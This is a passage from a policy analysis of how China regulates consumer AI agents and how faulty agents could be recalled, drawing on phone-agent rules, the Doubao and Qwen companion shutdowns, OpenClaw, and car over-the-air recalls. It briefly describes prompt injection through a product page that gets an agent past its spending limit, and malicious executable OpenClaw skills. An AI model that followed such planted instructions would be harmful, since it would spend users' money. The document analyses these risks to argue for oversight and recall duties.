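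A limited trial could prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a manufacturer updates the agent on 10 million phones, and the new version makes an unwanted payment for one user in 5,000 in the first week. If every phone gets the update at once, 2,000 people lose money. If 100,000 phones get it first, 20 people do, and their complaints ought to be enough to stop the release. But the manufacturer has to hear about them, and users may complain to the shop or the payment company instead.

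Expert review could also delay urgent repairs. If someone discovers a way to take over the agent, all 10 million phones stay exposed until the experts finish their review. MIIT could avoid this by letting manufacturers release urgent security fixes immediately and report them afterwards, but press accounts do not mention such an exception.

Xinhua, People's Daily Online and Shanghai Securities News also do not mention a starting date for the rules, or a duty to stop a bad update or restore the previous version. The safeguards in the update plan could include a way to restore the old version, and experts could insist on one. Stores must also set a deadline for fixing unsafe products or remove them. But as with Didi, removal would not repair the phones that already have the update. For cars, by contrast, Chinese regulators already treat some over-the-air repairs as recalls.

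The notice is not binding in itself, but manufacturers need network-access approval under the State Council's telecommunications regulations. App developers do not need that approval, so MIIT has to reach them through app stores. MIIT may find the declarations harder to enforce than the testing.

### The same agent under different rules

MIIT's approach has an odd result. A company could offer one shopping agent in three ways, with the same model and the same access to the user's payment account, and face quite different checks:

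| How the user gets the agent | Checks under the notice before release | Checks on updates | Main way to stop a faulty version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-installed on a phone | Compatibility, fraud risk and network-access tests | Plan and expert review | MIIT's control over network access |
| Downloaded from a phone's app store | Compatibility with the listed devices | Stores may offer only compatible versions | Correction by a deadline, or removal |
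| Used on a website | None | None | An order to suspend the service, if another law allows it |

The provider may still have to file all three versions as generative AI services. But the notice doesn't protect someone who uses the agent on a website, even though a double payment would cost them just as much. Stricter rules for phones have some justification, since a pre-installed agent can have deeper access to the system, and the phone's owner may not have chosen it or be able to remove it.

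### The case for light rules

Heavy rules raise costs and cause delays. Zhu Keli, who heads a research institute on the new economy, expects the notice to raise manufacturers' costs slightly at first and to drive out shoddy products later (People's Daily Online). A large phone maker can absorb those costs, but a three-person company with a birthday-planning agent might not survive a wait of several months, even though the agent's worst likely mistake is a wrong order. The company will also have changed the agent several times before an examiner finishes reviewing the first version.

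Supporters of light rules can add that simple limits keep the damage small, since an agent with a 700-yuan spending limit cannot lose more than that. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts are sceptical of catastrophic scenarios because people can always restrict an agent's spending, access and computing power, or shut it down.

That argument works for payments alone, but it is much weaker when an agent can also read messages. Many banks and shops confirm a person's identity by texting a code. An agent that can read the code can reset a password, approve a larger payment or perhaps raise its own spending limit. An attacker could then get past the limit by hiding an instruction in a product page that the agent visits. The agent can also do harm that no spending limit prevents, such as sending an angry draft to the user's employer. Xiang Ligang, the head of an industry alliance, told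 Shanghai Securities News that reliability in unfamiliar apps and with vague instructions was among the hardest problems for phone agents. He proposed making an independent security audit part of a mandatory standard for network access.

The party planner and the phone assistant should not face the same rules just because both are everyday products. It would be sensible to require an outside test for everyday agents that can both make payments and read messages, whether they come with a phone or run on a website. Other everyday agents could still launch without one.

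The arguments about cost and speed also apply mainly to checks before launch. They are much weaker against duties that begin when something goes wrong: telling users about a serious fault, reporting it to a named authority and stopping the faulty function. A company with a sound agent would spend almost nothing on these. The founders of the Wuzhen convention have already promised to develop emergency cut-offs and share information about risks, so they could hardly call such duties unreasonable. But for now, the guidelines and the pacts allow a company that finds its shopping agent paying twice to fix the fault in the next update without telling users, who must discover the double payments themselves.

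## Hosted and self-installed agents: Doubao, Qwen and OpenClaw

A company can fix a faulty agent only if it still has access to the agent. A hosted agent runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can change or stop every copy at once. A self-installed agent runs on a machine the user controls, and its developer may not know the copy exists. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba switched off the custom agents in their apps within days. A few months earlier, when the self-installed agent OpenClaw spread through China, the authorities had to rely mostly on warnings.

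### The rules on companion services

The July shutdowns came just as the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services (the companion measures) took effect. CAC, NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR had issued the departmental rule on AI companions on 10 April 2026. It contains no recall provision, despite SAMR's involvement.

The companion measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and speech to give the public continuing emotional interaction, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. A maths tutor is therefore exempt, but it might not be if it also asks a lonely pupil about her day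 every evening.

Providers may not foster emotional dependence or manipulate users into decisions that harm them. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact, so it must collect those details beforehand.

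A provider must also send a safety assessment to its provincial cyberspace office when it launches a companion service or adds companion features, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Doubao would pass the monthly-user threshold if one in 3,800 of its users talked to a companion.

Two articles of the companion measures come fairly close to a recall duty. Article 10 requires providers to monitor their services and correct systematic errors promptly. Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to act, for instance by restricting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records. The provider's next safety assessment must cover how it handled the problem. Providers must tell users that a service is ending (Article 20), but nobody has to tell them what was wrong with it.

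The fines are small. The authorities can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to make corrections or its violation is serious, and up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed, according to Latham & Watkins. They can also order it to stop the service.

### The July 2026 shutdowns

Doubao and Qwen users could give an agent a name, a personality and a style of speech, and they made tutors, assistants and companions. ByteDance said in 2024 that people had built more than 8 million agents on Doubao, which then had 26 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*. ByteDance has not published a newer count. Many of these agents probably did little except talk, so they would barely meet the definition of an agent in the May 2026 guidelines.

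The shutdowns took about two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 June | Tencent removed user-built agents from its assistant Yuanbao |
| 3–4 July | Doubao and then Qwen notified their users |
| 10 July | Qwen switched off humanlike and user-created agents |
| 14 July | NetEase Cloud Music closed its app Miaoshi |
| 15 July | The companion measures took effect, Doubao switched off its custom agents and Qwen ended its wider agent functions |
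| 15 October | Doubao's period for viewing and exporting data ended |

*ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) dates the notices to 3 June, which would have given users six weeks' notice. The correct date is probably 3 July, since Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* gives the notice period as ten days.

Doubao told its users that the reason was "product function adjustments", according to The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China’s new rules bite* (2026). The new rule is a likelier explanation. Lv reports that both companies cited uncertainty about it, because regulators had not yet released detailed standards. Alibaba took Qwen's agents offline until it could work out how to comply, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). In Ma and Zhang's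 *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (2026), internet commentator Liu Dingding suggests that the companies also wanted to prevent abuse by third parties and to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

The companies removed more than the rule seems to require. A custom agent that only taught algebra was presumably exempt, but it stopped working along with the companion agents. There were millions of agents, and users could steer a conversation with any of them towards their feelings, so closing the whole feature was probably easier than sorting the agents.

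Many users were upset. One woman, Li, told Fortune (2026) that it felt as if parents had forced her and her companion apart. Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, had exchanged hundreds of thousands of messages with a Doubao boyfriend over more than a year. Critics argued that if regulators were worried about children, the companies could have checked users' identities or charged for access.

Much of the anger was about the conversations. Doubao let users view and export them for three months. Reports about Qwen conflict. The Next Web says that its users lost their conversations at the shutdown, while TechNode (2026) reports that both platforms promised a transition period. Both companies recommended screenshots or text exports. At ten messages per screen, someone with 200,000 messages would need 20,000 screenshots, so people with long histories needed the text export to work well. One user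 complained on Weibo that there was no easy way to export conversations.

Article 16 of the companion measures requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat histories, so The Next Web overstates the problem when it says that the measures give users no right to take their data with them. But a copied transcript is just text, and neither company offered a way to move a character's memory into another product. Article 16 also came too late for Qwen's companions, which went offline five days before it took effect.

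It is unclear what happened to the data after 15 October. Ma and Zhang report that Doubao would delete everything permanently. Other accounts of the notice say only that users could no longer view or recover the data in the app and that ByteDance would handle it under its privacy policy. That could leave the company with copies its users cannot see.

### Why this was a withdrawal

ByteDance and Alibaba did not declare a defect in July or repair anything. ByteDance sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could build a new agent from scratch, so it had probably not concluded that companion agents were defective as such.

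Disabling a product may also count as a recall. If an agent makes people dependent on it, which the law now prohibits, switching it off removes the defect. ByteDance's switch-off could have been a recall if the company had found that certain agents encouraged dependence, told their users so and disabled those agents. But it closed good and bad agents alike without identifying a fault in any of them. Users who had spent a year with a companion did not learn whether it had been bad for them, and companies with similar features did not learn what to fix.

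ByteDance stopped every custom agent on Doubao at once, but a host can also remove only certain agents. Ma and Zhang report that Shanghai's internet office announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from platforms on 26 June, and that the AI company MiniMax has been taking down agents that help with sports gambling. A platform that can identify gambling agents could probably also identify agents that share a faulty payment tool.

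### OpenClaw and its add-ons

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, wrote OpenClaw and released it as open-source software. People install it on their own laptop or a rented server, connect it to a model from a supplier they choose and let it operate the computer for them. To book a train ticket, for example, OpenClaw can use the browser and files already on the laptop.

Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons downloaded from a public store called ClawHub. A skill can contain programs as well as instructions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub*, skills are folders of executable code that can directly access local files and the network without a sandbox. Adding one is therefore much like installing software from a stranger. In the last days of January 2026, at least 14 malicious skills disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools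 appeared in the store.

Installing OpenClaw is hard for people without technical experience. On a Friday in March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install it on their laptops, Fortune (2026) reported. People called installing the agent "raising a lobster", after its nickname. Baidu held similar events, and Chinese technology companies soon released their own versions of OpenClaw. WorkBuddy, on which the Mengniu employee built his agent for sick cows, is Tencent's desktop version, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

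### Warnings from Beijing, subsidies from the districts

On 10 March China's computer emergency response centre warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were weak and that an attacker who got in could easily take over the whole system (Liao and Chen, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, 2026). A day later MIIT's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", which included installing official updates, keeping the agent away from the open internet and giving it as few permissions as possible (Caixin, *Tech Brief (March 12)*, 2026). On 13 March a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that outsiders could reach many installations directly over the internet.

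On 22 March, the response centre and a national cybersecurity association published longer guidance, with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. Ordinary users should run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one), according to China Daily's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026). That would limit the damage well, but few people who needed an engineer to install the program will know how to set up a virtual machine.

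The authorities were stricter with their own staff. In March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing copies to their superiors for security checks and possible removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) adds that the ban extended to personal phones for some employees. This was the only official measure that reached copies already in use. It relied on employers, who can inspect office computers but mostly have to trust employees about their personal phones.

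Everyone else had to remove the agent themselves. Sellers on resale platforms soon offered to uninstall it for a fee, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). Some customers had presumably let someone else install it and did not know what to delete.

Meanwhile, six local governments published draft subsidy packages to spread OpenClaw within a week, worth up to 20 million yuan per recipient, according to *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026). Longgang in Shenzhen was first, on 7 March, followed by the high-tech zones of Wuxi and Hefei, the city of Changshu, Xiaoshan in Hangzhou and Qixia in Nanjing. Longgang proposed project subsidies of up to 2 million yuan and seed funding of up to 10 million, while Wuxi proposed subsidies of up to 5 million, according to Caixin (2026). Longgang also wanted free installation to be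 offered. On 14 March, days after the notices to state bodies, it held an OpenClaw conference with the start-up Moonshot AI, whose engineers installed the agent for visitors, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*.

The notices protected state computers, while most of the subsidies were for companies and developers, so the two policies do not quite contradict each other. But every free installation creates a copy that no outsider can later correct. The districts could have asked the installers, at almost no cost, to keep a list of owners who agreed to receive security warnings.

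### What each party can switch off

Steinberger and the other maintainers of OpenClaw can publish a corrected version or stop work on the project, but neither step changes a copy whose owner does nothing. Because the code is open, other people can also keep distributing old or modified versions. Chinese regulators have little power over the maintainers, as Steinberger is an Austrian who joined OpenAI in February 2026. Regulators can reach Tencent and Baidu much more easily, so a fault in OpenClaw's code would probably get an official remedy first in the Chinese versions.

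ClawHub controls new downloads. After the early attacks, it began checking every skill with the scanning service VirusTotal, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). The store computes a digital fingerprint of each skill and compares it with known files. It approves skills that look harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans skills daily in case any have turned malicious.

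Users who have installed a skill keep their copy after ClawHub removes it, as with apps removed from a phone's store. For a time, ClawHub's removals were also incomplete. The security group OpenSourceMalware found that deleted skills remained in a public backup of ClawHub's code, which many people copied for their own use.

Suppose 20,000 people have installed a skill that books train tickets and sometimes pays twice. ClawHub blocks it and publishes a warning. If half the users read the warning and half of those delete the skill, 15,000 copies are still in use. If a tool on Doubao had the same fault, ByteDance could turn it off for all 20,000 users that afternoon.

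Model suppliers have more power over agents, because an agent cannot plan without a model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed this on 4 April 2026, when it stopped subscribers from using their flat-rate plans with OpenClaw. They could still pay by use, at up to 50 times their previous monthly cost, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). In May, Anthropic restored support for outside agents under a separate monthly credit, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports. The dispute was about computing costs, but a supplier could cut off an agent in the same way for safety reasons.

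That remedy would stop OpenClaw for careful users as well as for those with a dangerous skill, and anyone could connect the agent to a different supplier. A user who runs a downloaded model at home has no supplier to cut them off. Worse, a malicious skill contains ordinary code, some of which may keep running when the agent has no model.

A cloud company has the most control over OpenClaw when the program runs on one of its servers. It can shut the server down, block outside connections or offer a clean installation, and it knows which customer to contact. If the owner stored passwords and account keys on the server, an attacker who has copied them can still use them elsewhere until the owner changes them. Cloud companies have no such control over the laptops of the people who queued outside Tencent, even though Tencent's own engineers installed the program.

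### Point 9 and the supply chain

The three bodies address this kind of problem in point 9 of the guidelines, on supply-chain security. In Geopolitechs' translation, they call for security standards covering an agent's whole life, from development to maintenance, and for tighter management of model access, API calls and extension tools. They also want to explore ways to share information about supply-chain risks and issue early warnings.

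This matches OpenClaw's structure well, since its model, main program and skills come from different suppliers. After the events of March, the drafters probably had such agents in mind, though they do not name any.

But the remedy in point 9 is mostly to share information. China already had alerts in March, but they depended on owners reading them, understanding them and acting. A shared warning system would still be an improvement if it named the faulty component and version, because the companies behind the Chinese versions could then block that component for their customers. Point 9 does not require them to do so, or make anyone responsible for copies already on people's computers.

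The three bodies come closer to a technical answer in point 2, which calls for tools that can detect and block an agent's improper behaviour and recover from it. Such a tool could run on the user's machine and stop the agent from loading a skill that the store has blocked. ClawHub's fingerprints would make it easy to compare a skill with the blocked ones, but the owner of an open-source agent could always remove the check.

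TC260's July guideline covers decommissioning, among other subjects. This is largely the provider's job when the agent is hosted. The owner of a self-installed agent has to delete the program and its skills, cancel its access to accounts and change any passwords it had access to, though most people would probably do only the first of these.

### Who controls which part

Control over an agent's five parts is divided quite differently in the two cases:

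| Part | Custom agent on Doubao | OpenClaw on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ByteDance | The model supplier, unless the user runs a downloaded model |
| Instructions | The user writes them, but ByteDance can disable them | The user, starting from the maintainers' defaults |
| Tools | ByteDance | ClawHub controls new downloads from its store, and the user controls installed skills |
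| Permissions | ByteDance sets the limits | The user, or the employer on an office computer |
| Memory | ByteDance, with a copy for users who exported one in time | The user |

Many agents fall between the two columns. If OpenClaw runs on a rented server, the user still chooses its skills and permissions, but the cloud company can shut it down. The Chinese versions of OpenClaw may be closer to Doubao if their makers can push updates to them, so a regulator would have to check each product individually. The platform proposed in point 4 of the guidelines could help, because it would record how developers deploy their agents.

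ByteDance's control over all five parts would make a recall on Doubao fairly easy, but it also let the company take away Yan's AI boyfriend with 12 days' notice. If she had built him in OpenClaw with a downloaded model, his memory would have been on her own computer, and no company could have switched him off. The companion measures might not have applied either, since they regulate services offered to the public. But if he had started urging her to stop eating, no provider would have noticed, and nobody outside her home could have switched him off.

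## Recall in Chinese law and the example of cars

Point 11 of the guidelines lists product recall as a measure for the upper tier but gives no procedure, so a regulator would have to take one from existing law. China's general recall rules deal with goods such as toys and kettles, and it is doubtful whether they cover an agent that a company offers as a service. Cars are a more useful model, because manufacturers in China have recalled millions of them by software update.

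### The general duty to recall

The Consumer Rights Protection Law imposes the broadest duty. Under Article 19, a business that discovers a dangerous defect in its goods or services must immediately report it to the authorities, tell consumers and take measures such as a warning, a recall or stopping the service. If the authorities establish the defect themselves, Article 33 requires them to order such measures. A business that refuses or delays can be fined up to ten times its illegal gains, or up to 500,000 yuan if it had none, and in serious cases it can lose its business licence.

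The Civil Code makes a producer or seller liable for the extra harm if it recalls a product late or badly, which adds an incentive to act quickly. The Product Quality Law defines products and defects but contains no general recall duty. *Research on Systematic Improvement of Product Recall System in China* (Zhao, Yang and Yang, 2024) finds conflicts and gaps between these laws.

The detailed procedure is in SAMR's interim provisions on consumer product recalls, a departmental rule that took effect in January 2020. It has three main definitions:

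- A consumer product is a product that consumers buy or use for the needs of daily life.
- A defect is an unreasonable danger to people or property that is common to a batch, model or category and comes from its design, manufacture or warnings.
- A recall is action by the producer to remove the defect or reduce the risk, for instance by correcting the warnings, or by repair, replacement or return.

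A software update could count as a repair under the last definition. The definition of a defect also fits some agent faults well. If an agent makes an unapproved payment in one booking out of 500, every copy has the same tendency, even though most users never see it. But an agent that sends an embarrassing draft to the user's boss is probably not a danger to people or property under that definition. A leaked identity number is a harder case, though the Personal Information Protection Law has its own duty to notify people of leaks.

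A producer has two working days to report a defect that has caused, or might cause, death, serious injury or major property loss. Once the producer concludes that the product is defective, it must stop sales and start the recall immediately. It has ten working days to send its recall plan to the provincial market regulator and another three to publish the details. It then reports progress every three months and keeps records for at least five years.

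If the producer does nothing, the market regulator can investigate and send it a notice to recall the product. The producer has ten working days to object, and the regulator must then examine its evidence. Only SAMR can issue a formal recall order under these provisions. This process is slow for software. The ticket agent that makes 200 unapproved payments a month would make about 90 more during the ten working days allowed for an objection.

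In practice, producers of consumer goods seldom recall products before a regulator investigates. Of China's 1,081 consumer product recalls in 2025, 970 (90%) followed investigations by regulators, according to GMT8 Press' *Last year, our country implemented a total of 1081 consumer product recalls* (2026). Li, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Research on the Collaborative Governance Mechanism of Consumer Product Recall*, model recall as a game in which the company knows more about the fault than the regulator does. They find that regulators with too little technical skill get too few recalls, while public anger can push companies into recalling too much. The gap in knowledge would be wider for an agent hosted on a company's own servers, such as ByteDance's, because a regulator cannot buy and take apart those servers as it can a kettle.

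### Is an agent a product?

There is a reasonable case that an AI agent is a consumer product. SAMR's definition of a consumer product does not require a physical object, and drug regulators already apply recall rules to standalone medical software. A company can also release the same faulty agent to a million people, just as a factory can ship a million faulty kettles. The three bodies call agents "products and services" and use the term "product recall" in point 11. The European Union's new product liability directive goes further and expressly treats software as a product. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

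The case against is probably stronger for hosted agents. Under the Product Quality Law, a product is something processed or made for sale, but users of a hosted agent receive no copy and often pay nothing. The people who run recalls also seem to think of products as physical objects. *Research on the Concept and Characteristics of Product Classification* (Song, Zhang et al., 2024), most of whose authors work at SAMR's recall centre, discusses borderline cases such as jet skis, fire extinguishers and supermarket lamps. It says that smart products need a case-by-case decision. It excludes parts that people do not use independently, which would probably rule out recalling an OpenClaw skill on its own.

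Chinese courts have barely addressed the question. In a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026, a user sued after a chatbot gave him wrong information about a college and promised him compensation for any mistake. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot as a service and applied ordinary fault liability, not the stricter liability for products, partly because a chatbot's answers are not usually very dangerous in themselves. That reason is weaker for an agent that can spend money, and the case was about compensation, not recall.

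The likely position depends on how the user gets the agent:

| Agent | Under SAMR's consumer recall rules? | Other possible basis for action |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-installed on a phone or household robot | Probably, as part of the device | Consumer law |
| Program that a consumer buys and downloads | Arguable | Consumer law |
| Hosted agent for consumers | Probably not | Consumer law, as a defective service |
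| Free open-source agent | Arguable, but it may have no producer in China | Few duties that anyone could enforce |
| Agent that a hospital or company uses for its work | No | Contracts and sector rules |

For imported goods, SAMR's rules treat the importer as the producer if the foreign company has not named anyone to handle recalls. This does not help much with OpenClaw, because the closest equivalent to an importer is a user who downloads it directly.

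Under Articles 19 and 33, it matters less whether a consumer agent is a "product", because both articles cover services. A provider whose shopping agent pays twice may already have to tell its users, although neither the guidelines nor the industry pacts require this. Article 33 empowers the "relevant administrative departments", not only SAMR, so CAC could argue that it is the relevant department for online services and order a provider to issue a warning or stop a dangerous agent. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this argument, or whether a double payment is the kind of danger to property that the law means.

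No recent amendment has settled whether an AI agent is a product. SAMR published a draft revision of the Product Quality Law for comment in October 2023, and Article 2 defines a product as an article (*wupin*) that someone has processed or made for sale. The Chinese word normally suggests a physical thing, so the wording is slight evidence against including agents. Comments closed on 18 November 2023, but the revision is not in the 2026 legislative plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee. That plan lists AI legislation only among the projects in preparation, with no date for a first reading.

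A mandatory standard might avoid the problem. The national standards agency (国家标准委) has started work on one for the basic safety of agent applications, according to its *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). The Standardization Law prohibits both products and services that fail a mandatory standard, so the finished standard would apply whether an agent is a product or a service. But it would not by itself create a recall procedure.

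### How the rules on car updates developed

Car recalls are covered by a State Council regulation, in force since 2013, which ranks above SAMR's consumer rules and has much heavier penalties. A carmaker that hides a defect, keeps selling defective cars or refuses an ordered recall can be fined between 1% and 10% of the value of the cars. For 100,000 cars worth 200,000 yuan each, that is between 200 million and 2 billion yuan. The heavier penalties may partly explain why carmakers wait for the regulator less often than makers of consumer goods. SAMR prompted only 55 of the 190 car recalls in 2025 (29%), according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

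Over-the-air updates created a loophole by letting carmakers fix a dangerous fault without telling anyone it had existed. In November 2020 SAMR issued a notice requiring manufacturers to file these updates with the regulator. A manufacturer that used an update to remove a defect also had to file a recall plan and follow the recall rules. If the update failed to remove the defect, or created a new one, it had to recall the cars again.

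According to Huanqiu, SAMR had received reports of 4,047 updates by the end of 2024. Few were recalls. Manufacturers carried out 19 over-the-air recalls in 2024, but these covered 4.07 million cars, or 36% of all the cars recalled that year. In 2025 there were 13, covering 1.76 million cars (26%).

In February 2025 MIIT and SAMR issued a joint notice that sorts updates by their effect:

| Effect of the update | What the manufacturer must do |
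|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File the update, then release it |
| Changes those parameters | Get a permit for the change and file before release |
| Involves automated driving at Level 3 or above | Get a permit under the rules for approving cars |
| Removes a defect | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

At Level 2, the driver must still watch the road, while a Level 3 system can drive the car by itself under certain conditions. The notice also adds details of Level 2 systems to the main technical parameters, so a manufacturer may need a permit to change those details.

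Manufacturers file with both MIIT and SAMR. According to the official explanation of the notice, they must give every update a unique identifier and keep both the original and the updated versions of the software. They also have 48 hours to report a crash that happens while driver assistance is on, or 24 hours if someone is hurt or killed. If a defect needs an urgent fix, the manufacturer can use the recall procedure. If the fix changes the main parameters, the manufacturer needs the permit before it can restart production. MIIT's later rules for phones seem to have no such procedure for urgent fixes.

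According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, the notice has no penalties of its own, so the authorities rely on those in the rules on recalls and vehicle approval. SAMR is to check updates to stop manufacturers from using them to conceal defects or evade responsibility. Manufacturers must explain each update to the owner and get the owner's confirmation before installing it.

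In August 2025, *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (Ge, 2025) reported on a further draft from SAMR and MIIT, which is more explicit. It would prohibit manufacturers from releasing updates they have not filed, sending owners software they have not fully tested, or using updates to hide defects. SAMR would make extra checks on companies that update often, and could push for a recall over poor safety instructions or a vulnerability to hackers. No final version seems to have been published.

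Newer measures cover the car as well as the update. Since January 2026, a mandatory standard on vehicle software updates has required new models to return to a working earlier version or remain in a safe state if an update fails. *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that another standard will require new models with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management from January 2027. *China orders carmakers to prepare recall plans* (Mishra, 2026) reports that in August 2026 regulators also told carmakers to submit recall plans for any defects they find in internal audits.

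### Tesla in 2024 and Xiaomi in 2025

Some software recalls address malfunctions. In February 2026 NIO recalled 246,200 cars because their instrument display and central screen could go black, Internet Info Agency reported, and the only remedy was a software update. Recalls of driver-assistance software are closer to the problems that agents pose, because the software may work as designed and still be dangerous.

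On 5 January 2024 SAMR announced that Tesla would recall 1,610,105 cars in China, built between August 2014 and December 2023. The problem was that drivers could misuse the driver assistance when Autosteer, the automatic steering function, was on, which made a crash more likely. Tesla provided a free over-the-air update with extra controls and warnings to keep drivers attentive. So SAMR accepted that a product can be defective because it makes misuse too easy. By the same reasoning, an agent could be defective if it asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

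Tesla had announced a similar recall of about two million cars in the United States a few weeks earlier. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began investigating whether that update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

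Xiaomi's recall followed on 19 September 2025 and covered 116,887 SU7 electric cars built between February 2024 and August 2025. SAMR said the Level 2 motorway assistance might not recognise, warn of or handle certain "extreme special scenarios" well enough, so the car could crash if the driver did not step in. Xiaomi was to fix this with a free over-the-air update. Six months earlier, three students had died when an SU7 hit a concrete barrier shortly after its driver took over from the motorway assistance. SAMR's announcement did not make clear whether that crash had led to the recall.

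It also did not specify the scenarios, so an owner could not tell whether they included roadworks at night, and an outside engineer could not check whether the update had dealt with them. Xiaomi presumably gave SAMR more detail, but other manufacturers could have learned from that detail too.

Neither recall seems to have a published completion rate. Chinese manufacturers send progress reports to SAMR, but the public normally sees only the announcement. The United States discloses more. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V082* (2026) covers a Volkswagen recall of 29,569 cars with a faulty rear-view camera display. Volkswagen had fixed 7,412 by the first report and 15,829 (54%) by the third, about nine months after it began notifying owners. Over-the-air recalls are probably faster, but nobody outside SAMR and the companies can check this without published figures.

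### Waymo and the school buses

The driverless taxis of Waymo, an Alphabet company, are a closer match to an agent that acts alone, since they have no driver to correct them. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 taxis because they could drive past a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. This is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Waymo had already updated all the taxis in November.

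The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 such incidents since the start of the school year, and it continued to record new ones after the update meant to prevent them. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry.

Waymo owns and runs its fleet, so it could find every car and had no owners to persuade. A completion rate of 100% still meant only that every car had the new software, not that the software was safe. Safety is hard to establish when errors are rare, because a small test could easily miss them, as with the ticket agent's unapproved payments. Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below one in 1,000. It can simulate many of these encounters, but a simulation may leave out whatever confused the cars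 in Austin.

### Is an update really a recall?

Carmakers have long disliked the word "recall". In 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it anachronistic and wrong for an over-the-air update. His objection to the name was reasonable, since the cars don't have to be returned and the update takes many owners only a few minutes. Headlines about 1.6 million recalled Teslas can also make a modest change to the warnings sound like a mass breakdown.

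Some owners have the opposite complaint, that an update lets the manufacturer off too lightly. It costs the company very little and may hide a hardware fault. For example, a manufacturer could lower the charging limit of an overheating battery instead of replacing it, leaving the owner with a shorter range. An update can also remove a function that the owner paid for.

The reply to both is that recall is a legal status and does not depend on how the repair reaches the car. In an ordinary update, a manufacturer can describe the change as an improvement. In a recall, it has to admit the defect, specify which cars have it, publish the remedy, report progress to SAMR and try again if the remedy fails. The owner of the weakened battery can at least read what was wrong and complain that the update has not fixed it. This reply is good if SAMR checks the remedy, but weaker if a recall ends once every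 car has downloaded the update.

### What makes car recalls work

Car recalls depend heavily on arrangements made before anything goes wrong. A company needs MIIT's approval to make and sell cars, so every car has a known manufacturer with something to lose. Every car also has an identification number, and update filings link it to a software version. Under SAMR's implementing rules for car recalls, manufacturers must be able to work out quickly which cars are defective and notify their owners.

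Owners have to register their cars, and SAMR shares information on sales, registrations, repairs and accidents with other departments. But recall notices may not reach owners of second-hand cars promptly, so SAMR advises them to check the cars' identification numbers themselves, according to Internet Info Agency. The manufacturer's own update channel solves much of this problem because it reaches the car whoever owns it, although the owner still has to confirm the update.

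Hosted agents already have some of these advantages. ByteDance can change an agent on Doubao without each user's confirmation, which puts it in a better position than Xiaomi and about the same position as Waymo. A car-style recall of a self-installed agent such as OpenClaw would reach only the users who chose to take part.

Engineers must also be able to reproduce the defect, which is harder for every kind of agent than for cars. After a crash, a manufacturer has the car's recorded data and can drive the same road again. Under SAMR's "sandbox supervision" scheme, manufacturers also test driver assistance in depth for up to two years after approval and try to recreate known failures. An agent that booked the wrong train may have read a web page that changed an hour later, and its model may choose a different step when given the same request again. Unless the provider has kept the page, the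 model version and a record of each step, it may be unable to find the fault or show that an update has fixed it.

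## How a recall of a software agent could work

No Chinese authority has published a procedure for recalling an agent, so any account of one must be pieced together from other sources, and regulators may well choose a different approach. The EU AI Act is the best starting point because it defines recall specifically for AI systems. Researchers have also proposed ways to pull back models and agents already in use, and China's rules for medical devices and cars provide some deadlines.

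### Recall in the EU AI Act

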